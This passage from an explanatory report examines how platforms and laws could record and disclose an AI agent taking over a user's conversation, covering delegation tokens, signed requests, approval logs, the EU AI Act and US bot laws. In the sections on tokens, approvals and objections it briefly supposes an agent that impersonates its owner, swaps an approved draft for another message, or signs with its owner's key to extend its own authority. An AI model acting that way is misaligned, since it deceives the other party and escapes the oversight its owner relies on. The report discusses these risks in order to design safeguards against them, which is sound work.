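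To get a delegation token, the agent's software sends an authorisation server one token that represents Nadia and another that represents the agent. The server checks both and, if its policy allows, issues a new token with fields such as these:

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| sub | Nadia | The person whose rights the token carries |
| act | Nadia's agent | The party using those rights now |
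| scope | Send messages in this thread | What the token permits |
| exp | 14:00 | When it expires |

The agent presents this token whenever it sends a message, so the platform can record both names from message 7 on. If the agent passes the job to another agent, the server can put one "act" field inside another to show the whole chain. Services must ignore the earlier agents when deciding whether to grant access.

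The field alone doesn't show that an AI was acting, because the actor could be another person or an ordinary program. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual draft due to expire on 1 November 2026, proposes a standard way to mark an actor as an AI agent. In a separate article, *Standardize act across assertion grants and JWT access tokens*, McGuinness also warns that the actor's name is "just a string", with no cryptographic guarantee that the named actor is the one presenting the token. The standard also lacks common rules for preserving and checking longer chains of actors, according to *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026).

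A token with no "act" field doesn't prove that Nadia was typing, because an agent that impersonates her has the same kind of token. Scopes are also usually too broad to express a rule such as "offer no guarantees". As in Luitel's shirt example, a token that someone approved weeks ago may still permit what today's instructions forbid.

### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth lets automated software sign the requests it sends to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a version in which the agent's provider publishes a public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address. The website then fetches the public key and checks the signature.

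On a platform that checks signatures, messages 1 to 6 would arrive unsigned and messages 7 to 10 signed, which would place the handoff in the 28 minutes between messages 6 and 7. Tom would learn of it only if the platform showed the result as a label.

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at that address signed certain parts of the request. It doesn't identify the user, show who operates the agent or prove that anyone authorised the message. By default, it doesn't cover the text of the message. Someone who intercepted a signed request could reuse the signature with different text on the same site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. The agent can prevent the text from being changed by also signing a hash of it, but this is optional in the draft.

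Signing is voluntary too, so an unsigned message may still come from an agent. natielimelech reports in *web-bot-auth* that OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent and that Cloudflare, AWS and Vercel can verify such signatures.

### AI co-author notes in software

Programmers already have a custom for crediting AI. Git, the most widely used system for tracking changes to code, stores each set of changes as a commit with a named author. A "Co-authored-by" line can credit someone else, and coding agents such as Claude Code can add one that names the AI, which anyone who can read the project's history can see.

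The line is ordinary text, so a programmer can delete it before sharing the commit or add it to work that no AI touched. It also applies to the whole commit and doesn't show which lines of code the AI wrote. Most importantly for handoffs, it records that an AI helped write the code but not who was in control, so an agent that commits code on its own leaves the same line as a programmer who reviews every suggestion.

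The Linux kernel's contribution rules use an "Assisted-by" line to name an AI tool and reserve the "Signed-off-by" line for a person, who certifies the right to submit the code. Chat records could similarly distinguish the AI that helped write a message from the person who takes responsibility for it.

### When a person approves an AI draft

If the agent drafts message 8 and Nadia taps "approve", the record should name the agent as the composer and Nadia as the person who decided to send it. It should also store a hash of the exact text she approved, so the agent can't get approval for one message and send another.

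The record could include how long the draft was on her screen, but it can't show whether she read it. At an ordinary reading speed, 31 words take about eight seconds, so a tap after one second suggests that she didn't read them all. Even a tap after a minute is weak evidence that she did, because she may have been looking elsewhere. The software should record what it can observe, such as "approved after one second, no edits", instead of certifying that she reviewed the message. If she approves ten drafts with a single tap, the log should show one approval for ten messages.

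Under the Commission's guidelines, a service that mixes human and AI replies must disclose which replies are the AI's, unless people have "properly reviewed and sent" them as the main party to the conversation. It isn't enough that a person could step in. Approving a reply with a one-second tap would probably not qualify, but "properly" is open to interpretation.

### The EU's duty to disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission, an agent that may contact people must reveal that it is an AI and name the person it acts for. The duty covers open-source agents too, and it falls on the company that provides the agent, so it applies even though Nadia is a private seller.

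The EU notice requirement covers a handoff in the middle of a conversation, because the notice is due by a person's first interaction with the AI system. Tom first interacts with the agent at message 7, 76 minutes after the conversation began, so the agent would have to identify itself there. If Matt Robb's keyboard sale had taken place in the EU, Muse would have had to tell the buyer that he was dealing with an AI.

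After that, one prominent notice is usually enough. The guidelines call for reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice, and require disclosure when someone asks or is likely to be confused. They don't require Nadia to announce her return. If the agent took over again later that afternoon, it might need to give a second notice, because the guidelines call for at least one at the start of each "interactive session", and whether her return ends the agent's session is open to interpretation.

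A recent amendment gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, such as text watermarks. It didn't delay the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, and an invisible mark doesn't satisfy that duty. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

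### State bot laws in the US

American states have narrower rules and revise them often. The table describes three state laws as passed or amended in the years shown.

| Law | When someone must disclose | Handoff at message 7 |
|---|---|---|
| California (2018) | When using a bot to deceive someone about its identity in order to promote a sale or influence a vote | Probably not covered, because Nadia wrote most of the messages |
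| Utah (2024, amended 2025) | When a consumer clearly asks a business whether it is using AI, or at the start of high-risk dealings with licensed professionals | Covered only if Tom asks and the seller is a business |
| Maine (2025) | When a chatbot used in trade could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human | Probably covered if the seller is a business |

California's law fits shared accounts badly because it defines a bot as an account where "all or substantially all" of the activity doesn't come from a person. An account that switches between Nadia and her agent may never meet that definition, even while the agent is deceiving Tom. Utah's law protects a business from enforcement if its AI identifies itself at the start and throughout the interaction, which encourages continuous labels but doesn't require them.

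Some laws do require reminders, but they cover chatbots that people knowingly talk to. New York's 2025 law on AI companions requires a reminder at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. The proposed federal GUARD Act would require chatbots to disclose before and during interactions that they aren't human, according to PYMNTS.

### The proposed AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026, and it is still a bill. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the bill would give people the right to have registered agents use large online platforms on their behalf. Each platform would have to provide an interface for these agents, and the agents would have to keep auditable records in real time.

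In principle, this would cover a switch at any point, because a record of every action would include the agent's first message. But the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user, which is how many shared identities work.

Tom might not benefit directly either. The June discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, which Warner (2026) published before introducing the bill, would require agents to give their records to the user on request. Its list of agents' duties doesn't include telling the other person in a conversation. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) said agents would have to make their authorisation clear to websites and online services, which would inform the platform but not necessarily Tom.

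The draft also lets users tell an agent to delete its records. This protects their privacy, but someone who expected a dispute could use it to destroy evidence. A platform's own copy of the log would reduce that risk.

### Objections to relying on records

People who want to hide an agent won't declare it. Even honest users have a reason to avoid labels, because readers trust labelled messages less as evidence of the sender's character. Platforms can partly address this by labelling every agent that connects through an official interface and restricting agents that connect any other way. Keeping a log can also protect owners from blame for agent messages they never saw. Neither labelling nor logging would catch someone who runs a modified agent through an ordinary browser, so voluntary records will be least complete where deception is most likely.

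Labels also get lost when people copy or forward messages. The platform can keep its own record and let people look up a message by its number or a hash of its text. Lookups would need limits, or strangers could use them to investigate private conversations. A hash lookup would also fail if someone had changed a word, since the hash would no longer match.

The most serious technical objection is that an agent may be able to use its owner's key. If it controls Nadia's unlocked computer, it can sign messages in her name, and the log will record them as hers. She could keep the key in her phone's security chip and unlock it with a fingerprint for each handoff. That would stop the agent from extending its own authority, but it wouldn't prove who typed each message. Requiring a fingerprint for every message would be tiresome, and she would probably soon approve requests by reflex.

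Detailed records can also harm privacy. Nadia's log shows when she was in a meeting and could reveal that she relies on AI because she has a disability or is writing in a second language. Jones and colleagues advise putting only necessary information in tokens, which may mean using a pseudonym. Luitel suggests that task references should be short-lived and contain no names, because even a random number can link someone's activity across services. The platform could show Tom only that an agent sent message 7, while the full log stayed encrypted on Nadia's phone unless a dispute arose. This works only if she keeps the log, so the parties would need to agree in advance how long to store it and what happens if it disappears.

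### Checking declarations with detectors

Detection is still useful for checking whether declarations are true. If Nadia's log lists message 7 as typed by her, but session data shows its 31 words appearing in a tenth of a second, there is reason to doubt the log. Wording that sounds like an AI's is weaker evidence against the log, because she may have pasted in a chatbot's text.

A declared handoff also makes a statistical test easier. When the observer had to search for the switch in Nadia's thread, a random order of her ten scores would have matched the real pattern about 1% of the time. If the log records that the agent took over after message 6, the observer only has to test whether the last four scores are higher than the first six. Just one of the 210 possible placements of the four highest scores puts them all last, so the chance of a random match falls to about 0.5%. Knowing the switch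 point would help much more in a long thread with many places where the switch could have happened.

A platform can also estimate how often people fail to declare an agent, using the same error-rate correction as the earlier estimate of how common handoffs are. Suppose it checks 10,000 threads whose owners declared no AI involvement, and a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate flags 585 of them. The estimated share with undeclared handoffs is then 1%, or about 100 threads. Chance alone could move the estimate by about half a percentage point either way. A small mistake in the assumed false positive rate would matter just as much, since the estimate would fall to about 0.4% if that rate were really 5.5%. The result would still help the platform judge whether its disclosure rules were working, even though most of the 585 flagged owners would have told the truth.

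Reliable logs could also improve the detectors. Most published tests use artificial documents or sessions that one person or agent controls throughout. If participants agreed to share threads with verified handoffs, researchers could measure error rates on real conversations, including short replies, approved drafts and moments when the account's owner briefly takes back control.
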